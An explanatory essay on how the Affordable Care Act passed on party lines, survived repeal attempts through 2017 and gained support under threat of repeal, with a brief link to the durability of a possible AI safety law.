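# The Survival of the Affordable Care Act and What It Shows About Party-Line Laws, Including a Possible AI Safety Law

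## What the Affordable Care Act does and how it passed

The Affordable Care Act (ACA), or Obamacare, is a United States federal law that extended health insurance to millions of uninsured people. President Barack Obama signed it on March 23, 2010. The law opened Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. It also subsidised private insurance for people with somewhat higher incomes and stopped insurers from refusing to cover sick people or charging them more. Scheffler, a legal scholar, credits the law with covering more than 40 million Americans and helping to bring the uninsured rate to its lowest level in history.

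No Republican in either chamber voted for the final bill, which makes the ACA a party-line law, meaning one that passes with no votes, or almost none, from the opposing party. Such a law has organised opponents from the start, and they usually return to power eventually. In the ACA's first decade, opponents brought more than 2,000 legal challenges and made more than 70 attempts at repeal in Congress, according to Scheffler. The law is still in force, though several of its parts are gone. Its history is also relevant outside health care. For example, people who want a law on the safety of advanced AI may have to ask whether one party could pass it alone and whether it would last.

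### The parts of the law and how they fit together

When Congress began work in 2009, most Americans already had insurance through an employer, Medicare (the federal programme for older people) or Medicaid. The drafters left all three in place. Oberlander (2016), in *Implementing the Affordable Care Act*, traces that choice to the failure of President Bill Clinton's plan in 1993–94, which had worried people who were content with their cover. The ACA therefore concentrates on people whom these arrangements missed, and it reaches them in two ways.

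One route to coverage is Medicaid, which before the ACA generally took only certain categories of poor people, such as pregnant women, children and people with disabilities. The Medicaid expansion offered it to all adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level. The federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people at first, and 90% later. The other route is private insurance. People with higher incomes and no cover from an employer can buy a plan on an exchange, a marketplace set up under the law. Most buyers receive a premium tax credit, an income-based subsidy.

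The drafters expected Medicaid to cover the poorest adults in every state, so the law gives those adults no tax credit. In 2012, the Supreme Court made the Medicaid expansion optional for states, and poor adults in the states that declined it were left with incomes too low for the credit. Scheffler estimates that around two million people were in this position in the ten states that still had not expanded Medicaid in July 2023.

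The private market needed bigger changes. Insurers selling to individuals used to set prices by health status and could turn people away. The ACA requires them to accept every applicant ("guaranteed issue") and forbids them to charge sick people more ("community rating"). On their own, these rules can cause what economists call adverse selection. Suppose nine healthy people each cost an insurer $1,000 a year and one sick person costs $31,000. With a single price for all ten, the insurer has to charge $4,000 to break even. Some of the healthy people will decide that is too much and wait to buy insurance until they need care, since insurers can no longer refuse them. If five leave, the remaining five cost $35,000, the price rises to $7,000, and more people leave. In the worst case, this cycle continues until the market collapses, which is known as a "death spiral".

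Two parts of the law instead encourage people to stay insured. The individual mandate required people to hold insurance or pay a penalty, and the tax credits make insurance cheap. The drafters had some evidence for the mandate. Scheffler recounts that a handful of states had tried the rules for insurers without one; premiums rose, and some of those states abandoned the reform. Massachusetts combined the rules with subsidies and a mandate in 2006, and later analyses found that its mandate did much to raise enrolment. Even so, the economists who feared a death spiral seem to have overrated the mandate. Congress set the penalty to zero in 2017, and although Scheffler reports that this led to higher premiums and more uninsured people, the exchanges kept running.

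Obama wanted the bill to cost less than $900 billion, and The Financial Express' *Senate passes health bill* (2009) put the Senate version at $871 billion over ten years to insure 31 million more people. To pay for it, Congress taxed expensive employer plans (the "Cadillac tax"), charged fees to insurers, drug companies and medical device makers, and put a Medicare tax on high earners' investment income. It also counted on the government spending less on care, and the drug and hospital industries had agreed to some of those savings in advance. Harry Reid, who led the Senate Democrats, claimed in the Congressional Record (2009) that the bill would cut the deficit by $132 billion in its first decade.

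The rest of the law depends much less on the taxes than on the other parts. Removing the tax credits would endanger the rules for insurers, while removing the Cadillac tax would increase the federal deficit without causing anyone's insurance to lapse. This difference partly explains which parts Congress later found easy to repeal.

### How it passed

Obama set out broad aims and left the drafting to Congress. The House passed its own bill on November 7, 2009, but the Senate's version became law because of the Senate's rules. Senators may debate a bill without limit unless 60 of the 100 vote to stop. *A Legislative History of the Affordable Care Act* (Cannan, 2013) shows that the Democrats, who had 58 senators and the support of two independents, needed every one of those 60 votes, or a Republican vote to replace any they lost.

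Max Baucus, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, sought Republican support for the bill. He and two other Democrats met with three Republican senators 31 times between June and September 2009, for a total of 60 hours, but they did not reach an agreement. Baucus later said that his draft was based largely on those discussions. Olympia Snowe, one of the three Republicans, was the only member of her party to vote for the bill in committee, but she joined the rest of her party in opposing it on the floor.

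Months of talks and a good deal of borrowed Republican policy won the bill only one Republican vote, in one committee. Oberlander points out that reliance on private insurance, purchasing pools and the mandate had all appeared in earlier Republican plans, and that a Republican governor, Mitt Romney, had agreed to much the same model in Massachusetts. He attributes the opposition mainly to the growing distance between the parties and to their close electoral contest. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, gave other reasons on the day of the vote, saying that the bill would not lower costs and that the public did not want it.

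Because no Republican would support the bill, Reid needed every vote in the Democratic caucus, and each member could demand changes. He dropped the "public option", a government-run plan to compete with private ones, because Joe Lieberman and Ben Nelson opposed it. Nelson also won limits on abortion coverage and extra Medicaid money for Nebraska. Reid put the text into an unrelated House bill on tax credits for military home buyers, since the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. On Christmas Eve, minutes after McConnell told the chamber that "this fight isn't over", the Senate passed the bill 60–39. According to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 396*, 58 Democrats and both independents voted yes, 39 Republicans voted no, and one Republican did not vote.

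The House and Senate would normally have settled their differences and voted again. But on January 19, 2010, Massachusetts voters elected a Republican, Scott Brown, to the late Edward Kennedy's seat, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote. They could no longer get an amended bill through the Senate, and the House would not pass the Senate's bill unchanged.

Democrats' solution was reconciliation, a procedure created by the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. It limits Senate debate on a budget measure to twenty hours, so the measure can pass by simple majority. But the Byrd Rule lets senators object to provisions that have nothing to do with the budget, which excludes most regulation. Democrats had preserved the option of using reconciliation in the spring of 2009 by writing the necessary instructions into that year's budget resolution. They planned for the House to pass the Senate's bill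 unchanged, and for both chambers then to pass a second bill amending it. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, said Obama had to sign the first bill before the Senate could take up the second.

The House passed the main bill on March 21, 2010, by 219 votes to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 165* shows that all the votes in favour came from Democrats and that 34 Democrats voted against. The House passed the companion bill that evening by 220–211, according to *219-212 and 220-211* (2010), an announcement from Nancy Pelosi's office. The companion bill increased the subsidies on the exchanges, delayed the Cadillac tax and began to close a gap in Medicare's drug coverage. Obama signed the main bill on March 23, and the Senate then passed the companion bill. The two statutes together make up the ACA.

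The exchanges, the rules for insurers, the mandate and the Medicaid expansion were all in the bill that the Senate passed with 60 votes. Congress then used reconciliation to amend it. Chief Justice John Roberts's statement that Congress passed "much of the Act" by reconciliation, quoted in *The Enactment of the ACA and the AHCA* (Blackman 2017), is therefore misleading. In a reconciliation bill, a ban on pricing by health status would probably have failed the Byrd Rule. So a party that holds 51 seats today could not simply repeat what the Democrats did.

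### Policy feedback

Democrats had some reason to think that the opposition would fade. Oberlander notes that Medicare had also been controversial and partisan before it passed, but Republicans adjusted to it once it proved popular. Political scientists call this policy feedback, the effect that a law, once in force, has on later politics through the people and organisations it benefits or burdens. As E. E. Schattschneider wrote, "new policies create a new politics." Paul Pierson made the idea more precise in 1993 by distinguishing resource effects, in which a policy gives people money or access they can use and will want to keep, from interpretive effects, in which it changes what people notice about government and how they see themselves.

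A law gains defenders this way only when people receive something from it, notice where it comes from, and act to keep it by voting, lobbying or turning up at meetings. A group that does all three is a constituency. Entrenchment is the process by which a law becomes hard to repeal or cut back. Any of the three steps can fail. For example, someone who gets subsidised insurance but thinks of it as an ordinary private plan will not fight for the law.

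Social Security, the federal pension programme of 1935, is the standard example. Franklin Roosevelt financed it with a payroll tax so that workers would feel they had earned their pensions, and boasted that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". Andrea Campbell later showed that the programme made older Americans the most politically active age group by giving them resources and a sense that their participation counted.

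But Social Security had a weak start. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, recall that workers began paying the tax in 1937 but were not due to receive pensions until 1942. A rival programme of means-tested aid paid out at once and was more popular. A Democratic Congress moved the first pensions forward to 1940, raised them and extended benefits to surviving dependants, and another Democratic Congress strengthened the programme again in 1950. Social Security gained its reputation as politically untouchable only after these changes. Roosevelt's boast came true because his party stayed in power long enough to fix the programme's design.

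Patashnik and Zelizer use cases like this to argue that feedback is conditional, and the ACA had many of the handicaps they list. Medicare was running within a year of passage, but the ACA's main coverage provisions did not start until 2014, partly because a later start kept the ten-year cost down. Scheffler calls such choices "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" because they help a bill pass but leave the law weaker afterwards. The statistical research that Patashnik and Zelizer review is mixed on the prospects of a law like the ACA. Laws passed when one party controls both Congress and the presidency tend to persist in their original form. But laws that many members opposed are more likely to be amended, and programmes are ended more often when the Congress that inherits them differs in party from the one that made them.

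Laws can also produce self-undermining feedback, which weakens their support, for instance by creating visible losers or hiding their benefits. In 1988 Congress voted by large majorities to add drug coverage to Medicare and charge better-off pensioners an extra premium of up to $800. Opponents spread the false claim that every pensioner would pay the maximum, support collapsed even among those who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. The ACA risked a similar loss of support in late 2013, when insurers cancelled several million individual policies that did not meet the new rules, after Obama had promised that people who liked their plans could keep them.

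### Three meanings of survival

People who say the ACA survived can mean different things. They may mean that the statute is still on the books, because Congress has not repealed it and the Supreme Court has never struck it down. They may mean that it still performs its main functions, which are to provide Medicaid to poor adults and let other people buy subsidised insurance whatever their health. Or they may mean that its original 2010 provisions are intact.

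The ACA fully passes the first test. It performs its functions well, with a large exception for poor adults in the states that refused the Medicaid expansion. It fails the third test. Scheffler describes a law that has kept its central parts but lost the mandate penalty, the Cadillac tax, the fees on insurers and device makers, and a whole programme of long-term care insurance, some of them before they took effect.

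None of the three tests can stand in for the others. Congress left the mandate in the statute but set its penalty to zero, so it now does almost nothing. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that opponents can deprive a programme of money or pass new policies that make it ineffective, without repealing it. The test of original provisions is misleading because improvements count as damage. Social Security would have failed it by 1939, the year Congress began to rescue the programme. The test can also miss real losses. Congress enlarged the ACA's premium tax credits in 2021 and let the increase lapse at the end of 2025. That returned the subsidy to its earlier terms, but people who had come to rely on the larger one had to pay more for their insurance.

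## Repeal attempts in Congress, 2010 to 2017

### What the vote cost Democrats

In November 2010, eight months after the ACA passed, Democrats lost 63 seats in the House of Representatives and their majority. A president's party usually loses seats at a midterm election, and the economy was weak, so the defeat alone does not show that voters were punishing the health law. But the loss was larger than the median academic forecast of 44 or 45 seats, according to *The effects of health care reform in 2010 and beyond* (Nyhan, 2012).

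In *One Vote Out of Step?* (2012), Nyhan, McGhee and colleagues compared Democratic incumbents who voted for the ACA with similar incumbents who voted against it. They found that supporting the law reduced an incumbent's vote share by about 5.8 percentage points. In their simulations of the 2010 election, if every Democrat in a competitive district had voted no, the party would have kept 25 more seats on average and had a 62% chance of holding the House. Survey data suggested that most of the penalty arose because voters saw the law's supporters as more liberal, and so further from their own views.

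Another survey analysis, described in LegBranch's *Do roll call votes influence member reelection prospects?*, supports the same conclusion. It matched more than 30,000 voters to their representatives and found that most roll calls had little to do with whether people backed the incumbent, with the ACA as the exception.

The figure of 25 seats is easy to misread because Democrats could not have passed the law if everyone in a competitive district had opposed it. The ACA would have failed in the House if four supporters had switched. John Sides, one of the co-authors, acknowledged in The Monkey Cage's *Health care reform counterfactuals* (2012) that if the law had failed, voters might have judged Obama's presidency a failure, and donors and activists might have lost heart.

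Critics also objected that Republicans could have attacked Democrats for another vote instead, such as the one for the 2009 economic stimulus. John Sides agreed that the stimulus was the most promising alternative but doubted that it could have done as much damage. Democrats had lost only one or two points for each controversial vote from President Clinton's first two years. Democrats very probably lost seats because of the ACA vote, but it is much less certain that they lost the House because of it.

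### Repeal votes under Obama

The new House voted to repeal the ACA on January 19, 2011, by 245 to 189, with every Republican and three Democrats in favour. Senate Democrats then defeated the measure, which Obama had said he would veto. By March 2014, House Republicans had held 54 votes on repealing all or part of the law. Scheffler gives the usual total of more than 70 attempts, but counts that high tend to include bills that would only have modified or limited the ACA.

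In the autumn of 2013, House Republicans refused to fund the federal government unless the Senate accepted changes to the ACA. They passed three versions of a funding bill, the last of which would have delayed enforcement of the individual mandate. Senate Democrats insisted on a bill without conditions. Much of the government shut down for more than two weeks, starting on October 1, but Republicans won no important change to the law.

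Republicans had still not agreed on a replacement for the Affordable Care Act. In August 2013 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, told a party meeting that most members of Congress would have "zero answer" if voters asked them for one. Reason (2014), which quotes him, objects that conservatives did have ideas about health policy. But the party did not have to choose between them while Obama was president.

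By 2015 Republicans also controlled the Senate, and they used reconciliation to write a repeal bill that could pass there by simple majority. The House passed the final version on January 6, 2016, and Obama vetoed it two days later. The House then voted 241–186 to override the veto, well short of the required two-thirds. In *How Repealing Portions of the ACA Would Affect Health Insurance Coverage* (2017), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for Congress, estimated that the bill would have left 18 million more people uninsured in the first year and 32 million more by 2026. Because everyone expected the veto, the bill's supporters could tell conservative voters that they had kept their promise, knowing that none of their constituents would lose insurance.

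### Why opponents kept fighting

Opposition this persistent is rare. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan 2025) counts only three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure passed by Congress. The targets were Prohibition, the ACA, and a clause of the 1947 Taft–Hartley Act that lets states pass "right-to-work" laws, which unions oppose. Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded.

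Opponents of earlier social programmes usually gave up sooner than the ACA's opponents did. Patashnik and Oberlander, in a 2018 article for Good Authority, a politics website, recall that the Republican candidate for president in 1936 called for repealing Social Security. By the early 1950s, large majorities in both parties were voting to raise its benefits. Resistance to Medicare faded even faster. Obama's adviser David Axelrod expected much the same for the ACA, predicting that Americans would be "very, very happy with it" once they knew the law (quoted in Oberlander and Weaver, *Unraveling from Within?*, 2015).

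Patashnik and Oberlander base part of their explanation on the law's design. The ACA works through several programmes and many private insurers, so its beneficiaries do not form one recognisable group. Taxes on the wealthy pay for much of it, so beneficiaries cannot say they earned their benefits the way pensioners can. It also helps working-age adults without jobs, who some conservatives think should have to work for their benefits.

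The rest of their explanation concerns the Republican Party. Activist groups and large donors encourage members to keep fighting even when they are unlikely to win. For decades Republicans expected to remain in the minority, so they took what concessions they could get and moved on. Now control of Congress is in doubt at almost every election, which gives the party more reason to wait for a majority. In *After Defeat*, the longer study behind the article, Patashnik and Oberlander also point to changes in conservative ideology, which help explain why opponents saw a fairly moderate law as a threat.

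Some evidence suggests that donors played a role. Haeder and Rocco (2018), in *Despite Democrats’ takeover of the House, don’t expect Republicans to give up*, found that business contributions were the most important factor in whether a member introduced bills to undo the ACA. This doesn't show that the contributions led to the bills, because donors may have given to members who already wanted repeal.

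The explanation based on the party seems to account for more than the one based on the law's design. If the ACA's beneficiaries were too scattered to defend it, Republicans should have been able to repeal it once they had the votes.

### The bills of 2017

In January 2017 the ACA faced what political scientists call a policy threat, meaning that its opponents held enough power to repeal or weaken it. Donald Trump had promised to repeal and replace the law, and Republicans held the House and 52 of the 100 Senate seats. An ordinary bill would have needed eight Democratic votes to end debate. Under reconciliation, Republicans could lose two of their own senators and still win with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. On January 12 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to pass the budget resolution that allowed them to use reconciliation.

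Reconciliation limited what Republicans could put in a repeal bill. Under the Byrd Rule, they could cut Medicaid, end the tax credits and reduce the mandate's penalty to zero, since all of these affect the budget. They could not simply repeal the rule that insurers must accept every applicant, or replace the old insurance regulations with new ones. A bill aimed at full repeal would therefore have kept the rules for insurers but removed the tax credits and penalty that supported them, which risked a death spiral, in which healthy people drop their coverage and premiums keep rising.

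The procedure also required the Senate's bill to reduce the deficit by at least as much as the House's (Business Insider, *The CBO says the newest Republican healthcare bill would leave 'millions' more*). Because Republicans also wanted to repeal many of the ACA's taxes, they had to cut spending on coverage by more than those taxes had raised. In the bill the House passed, the coverage provisions saved $783 billion over ten years and the other provisions, mostly tax cuts, cost $664 billion, according to CBO (2017).

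House leaders published that bill, the American Health Care Act, on March 6. It would have replaced the ACA's tax credits with less generous ones and cut Medicaid heavily. The Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative House Republicans, thought it left too much of the ACA in place. Its members dismissed the bill as "Obamacare Lite" and forced Speaker Paul Ryan to cancel the vote, according to Béland, Rocco and Waddan (Policy Options, 2018). Ryan withdrew the bill on March 24.

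Republicans revived the bill with an amendment named after Representative Tom MacArthur of New Jersey. It would have let states waive the ACA's list of benefits that insurers must cover and allow insurers to charge sick people more after a lapse in coverage. This won over most of the Freedom Caucus, and the House passed the bill on May 4 by 217 votes to 213. PBS (2017) reported that the House voted before CBO had produced an estimate. Later that month, CBO warned that about a sixth of the population lived in places where the insurance market would start to become unstable in 2020 under the bill, and that some sick people there might not be able to buy comprehensive insurance at all.

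Senate leaders wrote their own version, the Better Care Reconciliation Act, which drew its largest savings from Medicaid. According to CBO's *H.R. 1628, the Better Care Reconciliation Act of 2017* (2017), federal Medicaid spending on the adults whom the ACA had made eligible would have fallen from $134 billion to $17 billion in 2026. KFF Health News' *Repeal-Only Bill’s Estimated Impact* reports that at least four Republican senators refused to support the bill, so Mitch McConnell, the majority leader, turned to one that repealed much of the ACA without replacing it. CBO's *H.R. 1628, Obamacare Repeal Reconciliation Act of 2017* (2017) projects that under this second bill, about half the population would have lived in areas where no insurer sold individual policies by 2020, and premiums would have roughly doubled by 2026.

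On July 25 the Senate split 50–50 on whether to open debate, and Vice President Mike Pence broke the tie in favour. The Better Care bill failed the same day, 43–57, and the repeal-only bill then failed 45–55. McConnell's last resort was a "skinny" bill, which would mainly have removed the individual mandate and a similar requirement for larger employers, but kept the Medicaid expansion and the tax credits. The Senate rejected it 49–51 overnight on July 27–28.

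Three Republicans joined the Democrats in that vote: Susan Collins of Maine, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and John McCain of Arizona. Collins and Murkowski had opposed the effort all week and were the only Republicans who voted against opening debate on July 25. McCain had voted to open debate, and his vote against the skinny bill was a surprise. According to Béland, Rocco and Waddan, he objected mainly that party leaders had "rammed through" the legislation and that it did not "actually reform" health care. Those objections were about how the Senate had made the bill and how little was in it, and they don't show that he wanted to keep the ACA.

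Republicans made one more attempt in September. Lindsey Graham and Bill Cassidy proposed to turn much of the ACA's funding into block grants, fixed sums that states could spend largely as they chose. The plan would have moved money from states that had expanded Medicaid to states that had not. Cassidy kept revising it to win over reluctant colleagues, as Jefferson Public Radio's *'Millions' Fewer Would Have Coverage Under GOP Health Bill, Says CBO Analysis* (2017) notes. But Republicans' authority to pass a bill by simple majority ran out on September 30, and the budget office said it needed several more weeks to produce exact figures. McCain and Rand Paul of Kentucky announced they would vote no, so one more Republican no vote would defeat the bill. On September 26 McConnell said there would be no vote.

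The table gives the budget office's estimate of how many more people each bill would have left uninsured in 2026. The office expected 28 million people to be uninsured that year if the law stayed as it was.

| Bill | What happened to it | Additional people uninsured in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 repeal bill | Obama vetoed it | 32 million |
| American Health Care Act, March version | Ryan withdrew it | 24 million |
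| American Health Care Act, May version | The House passed it, 217–213 | 23 million |
| Better Care Reconciliation Act, July 20 version | The Senate rejected the bill, 43–57 | 22 million |
| Repeal without replacement | The Senate rejected it, 45–55 | 32 million |
| "Skinny" repeal | The Senate rejected it, 49–51 | 16 million |
| Graham–Cassidy | McConnell dropped it | "Millions", with no exact figure |

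*Skinny repeal* (Ashok, 2017) takes its figure for the skinny bill from a budget office estimate dated the day before Republicans released the final text. The figure is probably too high, because nearly all of it depends on the mandate, and economists seem to have overestimated the mandate's importance. The other estimates have the same problem to some degree, especially for the early years, though those bills would also have cut Medicaid and the subsidies directly. These were still the best estimates available to senators in 2017.

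### Why the bills failed

Some people think repeal failed because so many Americans stood to lose insurance. Others attribute the failure to Republicans' disagreements over a replacement, or to luck. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

If Republicans feared the law's beneficiaries, they would have supported repeal when it could not become law and backed away once it could. The Senate's record fits this well. In December 2015, Republican senators passed a repeal bill that Obama was certain to veto. In July 2017, with Trump ready to sign, seven Republicans helped defeat another. Each bill would have raised the number of uninsured people by 32 million, and the Senate's membership had changed little between the two votes.

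Fear of angering beneficiaries could also explain why the skinny bill, which left Medicaid and the subsidies alone, got the most votes in the Senate. Republican leaders had shown signs of the same worry in 2015, when the Supreme Court rejected a case that could have ended subsidies for 6.4 million people, most of them in conservative states. A press report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *The Politics Of Obamacare After King v. Burwell* described the leaders as "privately relieved". Brookings' *Obamacare’s popularity is the Republicans’ problem* gives a similar explanation for the whole period, arguing that voters came to like the law once they received its benefits.

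Fear of voters explains the House vote less well. After the House passed its bill in May, a poll that Béland, Rocco and Waddan cite found that only 21% of Americans supported it, yet 217 Republicans had voted for it. Perhaps they voted before the budget office reported because they feared its estimate, but if so, the fear did not stop them. Collins voted no in July 2017 even though Maine had not yet expanded Medicaid, so she had fewer beneficiaries of the expansion to worry about than some Republicans who voted yes. Insurers, hospitals and some governors were also lobbying against repeal, so senators' votes alone cannot show how much of their caution was about voters.

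If Republican disagreement explains why repeal failed, bills should have come under attack from both wings of the party, and concessions to one wing should have lost votes in the other. This explains the withdrawal in March much better than fear of angering beneficiaries does, because the members who blocked that bill wanted to repeal more of the law. Haeder and Rocco found that membership of the Freedom Caucus was by far the best predictor of Republican opposition to it. In July, the conservatives Mike Lee and Rand Paul joined moderates to defeat the Better Care bill.

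Béland, Rocco and Waddan think that Republicans struggled to repeal the ACA partly because it already included several of their market-based ideas. When the party moved on to tax cuts, which nearly all its members wanted, it passed a bill by the end of 2017 that also ended the individual mandate's penalty.

Disagreement cannot fully explain the failure either. House Republicans settled their differences in six weeks, and the skinny bill failed even though it avoided the question of a replacement. More importantly, the disagreement was largely about the beneficiaries. Republicans argued over how much to cut Medicaid and the subsidies, and whether sick people should have to pay more. If none of them had minded adding 32 million people to the uninsured, they could have passed the repeal-only bill without agreeing on anything else. Fear of beneficiaries and disagreement over a replacement therefore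 seem to be parts of one explanation. The moderates would not accept coverage losses as large as conservatives wanted, and reconciliation left few ways to satisfy both.

A small change in circumstances would have been enough to reverse the skinny bill's defeat, as we would expect if the outcome was a matter of chance. One more yes vote would have produced a tie, which Pence would have broken in the bill's favor. McCain's stated reasons for voting no had little to do with his constituents' insurance, so another senator in his seat might well have voted yes.

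No single senator could have saved the bills that would have dismantled the ACA's coverage, because the Better Care bill was seven votes short of a tie and the repeal-only bill was five short. The skinny bill, as written, would have kept the Medicaid expansion and the tax credits. Its main effect would have been to end the mandate, and Congress eliminated the penalty for violating the mandate five months later anyway. The skinny bill would have been more dangerous to the ACA if the House and Senate had then used it to negotiate a larger repeal, but negotiators would have faced the same divisions.

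Chance probably mattered more through its effect on how many seats Republicans held. A few more Republican senators would have offset McCain's vote and perhaps those of some moderates. But in December 2017 Doug Jones, a Democrat, won a special election in Alabama, which cut the Republican majority to 51 seats and meant McConnell could lose only one vote.

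## How coverage and the threat of losing it changed public opinion

The ACA did not become popular when people started to use it. Its main benefits began in 2014, when the first exchange plans and the Medicaid expansion took effect. By October of that year, millions of people had gained insurance, but only 36% of Americans had a favourable view of the law, down from 42% in October 2010. The favourability figures come from polls by KFF, a health policy research organisation, collected by Brookings. The crash of the exchange website when it opened in October 2013 probably explains some of the drop.

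The people who gained insurance may have liked the law but been too few to move a national poll. Or they may not have realised that their insurance came from the law, or may have disliked it anyway because of their party. Ordinary polls can't distinguish between these explanations because each one samples different people. Some political scientists therefore used panel studies, interviewing the same people repeatedly over several years.

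### People who gained coverage

*When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* (Jacobs and Mettler, 2018) reports on a survey of 1,200 adults that began in the autumn of 2010. Interviewers went back to the same people in 2012 and 2014, and 792 of them answered in 2014. The survey asked how much the law had affected their family's access to insurance and care, and whether they viewed the law as a whole favourably.

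People who became insured between 2010 and 2014 had 2.7 times the odds of reporting that the law had a greater effect on access, compared with people insured in both years. People who said they had benefited from the subsidies also reported a greater effect. Party affiliation made no significant difference to these answers.

But gaining insurance had no significant effect on opinions of the law as a whole, even though many beneficiaries noticed that they had benefited. Democrats and people who trusted the government became more favourable, while Republicans and people who distrusted the government became less so. People who lost their insurance or remained uninsured turned somewhat against the law. In 2014, personal experience of coverage seems to have affected overall opinion mainly through self-undermining feedback.

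The strongest predictor of support was the belief that the law had helped the country as a whole. Jacobs and Mettler take this as evidence that voters care about more than their own interests. They may be right, but people who already like a law tend to say it helps the country. The study adjusts for people's opinions of the law in 2010, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people could have changed their minds about the law after 2010 and only then about its effects.

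*Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* (Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, 2023) summarises several other early studies that found party affected how people responded to the law. Katherine McCabe found in 2016 that people whose insurance improved came to view the ACA more favourably. But Democrats were more likely to credit the law for an improvement, and Republicans were more likely to blame it when their insurance got worse. In 2017 Lerman, Sadin and Trachtman found that strong partisanship discouraged Republicans from enrolling in the ACA's insurance plans, so some of the people the law's supporters most needed to persuade never tried the coverage.

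This reluctance seems to have weakened since. Brookings cites a KFF finding that 45% of people who buy their own insurance, mostly through the exchanges, are Republicans.

An early panel study by Hosek was more encouraging for the law's supporters. It followed people through 2013 and 2014 and found that some experiences with the ACA improved opinions of the law among those who enrolled in exchange plans, whatever their party. Galvin and Thurston (2017), in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, add that opinion worsened among people who did not gain insurance. Some of the decline came in states that had refused the Medicaid expansion, where voters may have blamed those who wrote the law for their own state government's decision.

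Hosek's result may be consistent with Jacobs and Mettler's, because Hosek looked at people in exchange plans, while Jacobs and Mettler grouped together everyone who had gained insurance by any route. A panel of 792 people would also have included few people who gained insurance, so it could have missed a modest effect. The early evidence suggests that gaining coverage increased support for the law among some people, but among too few or by too little to overcome the division between the parties.

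### Turnout where coverage grew

A constituency also has to act, for instance by voting. Because some states expanded Medicaid and others refused, researchers could compare places where coverage grew quickly with places where it did not. According to *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* (Galvin and Thurston 2018), Clinton and Sances compared counties in this way and found that where insurance coverage rose more, voter registration and turnout also rose in 2014, by up to three percentage points. By 2016 the difference had disappeared.

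Three points could decide a close election, but an effect that lasts for only one election does not build a constituency. The reason it faded isn't clear. Presidential elections attract many people who skip midterms, so health coverage may have had less room to raise turnout in 2016. That would not explain why the gain in registration disappeared too, unless people elsewhere were also registering for the presidential race.

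County figures also don't show who the extra voters were. They might have been people with new insurance, their relatives, or people whom local campaigns had mobilised for other reasons. Hopkins and Parish used similar comparisons between places to study how the Medicaid expansion affected attitudes to the ACA. Such comparisons have an important advantage over a national panel because they include places the policy did not reach. But states that expanded Medicaid differed politically from those that refused, so a researcher has to show that opinion or turnout would have moved the same way in both without the expansion.

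### How a threat can build support

None of the early panel studies covers a period when repeal was a real possibility, because Obama could veto any repeal bill until 2017. Mettler and colleagues argue that this matters because people respond differently to a benefit once they might lose it.

The argument rests partly on the history of Social Security. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration proposed to cut benefits for early retirees, tighten the rules for disability payments and slow the growth of benefits. Andrea Campbell found that political participation by older Americans rose sharply in response. Paul Pierson found that cutting social programmes was similarly dangerous for politicians in Britain under Margaret Thatcher.

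Mettler and colleagues give two reasons why a threat might have this effect. The first is salience, meaning that people pay more attention to a benefit when it is in danger. Someone who has never thought much about the ban on insurers refusing sick applicants may start to value it when Congress debates weakening it. The second is loss aversion, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described as the tendency to give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain. Someone who was only mildly pleased to get Medicaid may be furious at the idea of losing it.

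But supporters of the party making the threat also have a reason to side with their leaders. Under the theory, the effect of benefits therefore depends on how divided the parties are and whether opponents have the power to repeal the law. Party loyalty should cancel that effect in only one of the four combinations.

| | Parties less divided | Parties deeply divided |
|---|---|---|
| Little threat of repeal | Benefits build support (the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education) | Party loyalty overrides the effect of benefits (the ACA, 2010–2016) |
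| Serious threat of repeal | Benefits build support (Social Security in the early 1980s) | Benefits build support, even among some opponents (the ACA in 2018) |

### What changed between 2016 and 2018

Mettler and colleagues tested the theory by interviewing the same panel again in 2016 and 2018. The original 1,200 people included a national random sample of 1,000 and an extra 200 working-age adults from households with incomes below $35,000. Interviews took place every two years, in September and October. All the waves together gave 2,544 observations, with many people counted more than once. Respondents rated the ACA from 1 (strongly unfavourable) to 9 (strongly favourable), with 5 as neutral.

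The researchers used a statistical model that predicts a person's rating from their rating in the previous wave, their party and several other characteristics. It also includes a term for the year 2018, which represents the threat. In one version, the 2018 term adds 0.840 points to everyone's rating but subtracts 0.096 for each point on a seven-point party scale. Strong Republicans are 1 on that scale, independents are 4 and strong Democrats are 7. The shift in 2018 was therefore:

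- 0.840 − (1 × 0.096) = 0.744 for a strong Republican
- 0.840 − (4 × 0.096) = 0.456 for an independent
- 0.840 − (7 × 0.096) = 0.168 for a strong Democrat

So opinion of the law improved most among the people who liked it least, which is not what we would expect if Republican voters were simply following their leaders. But the improvement was small compared with the gap between the parties. With people's earlier ratings held constant, the same model implies that the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats shrank from about 3.2 points before 2018 to about 2.7 points in 2018. A fuller version of the model predicts that strong Republicans' average rating rose from around 3 to around 4, which is still unfavourable. Most of them had become less hostile to the ACA but still did not support it.

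The effect on people with low incomes was larger. Before 2018, income made no significant difference to opinions of the law once the researchers accounted for party and other factors. In 2018, people with household incomes below $35,000 moved 0.65 points further in the law's favour than otherwise similar people with higher incomes. They were also the most likely to need the Medicaid expansion or a large subsidy. By contrast, Campbell found that the threat to Social Security roused richer and poorer pensioners almost equally.

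Opinion also improved more among people who thought the law had done little for their own access to care. By 2018 they viewed it about as favourably as people who thought it had done a great deal. Mettler and colleagues suggest that the threat made people notice benefits they had overlooked, such as protection against losing insurance through illness. Some may also have valued the law for the sake of relatives or neighbours, or in case they needed it later.

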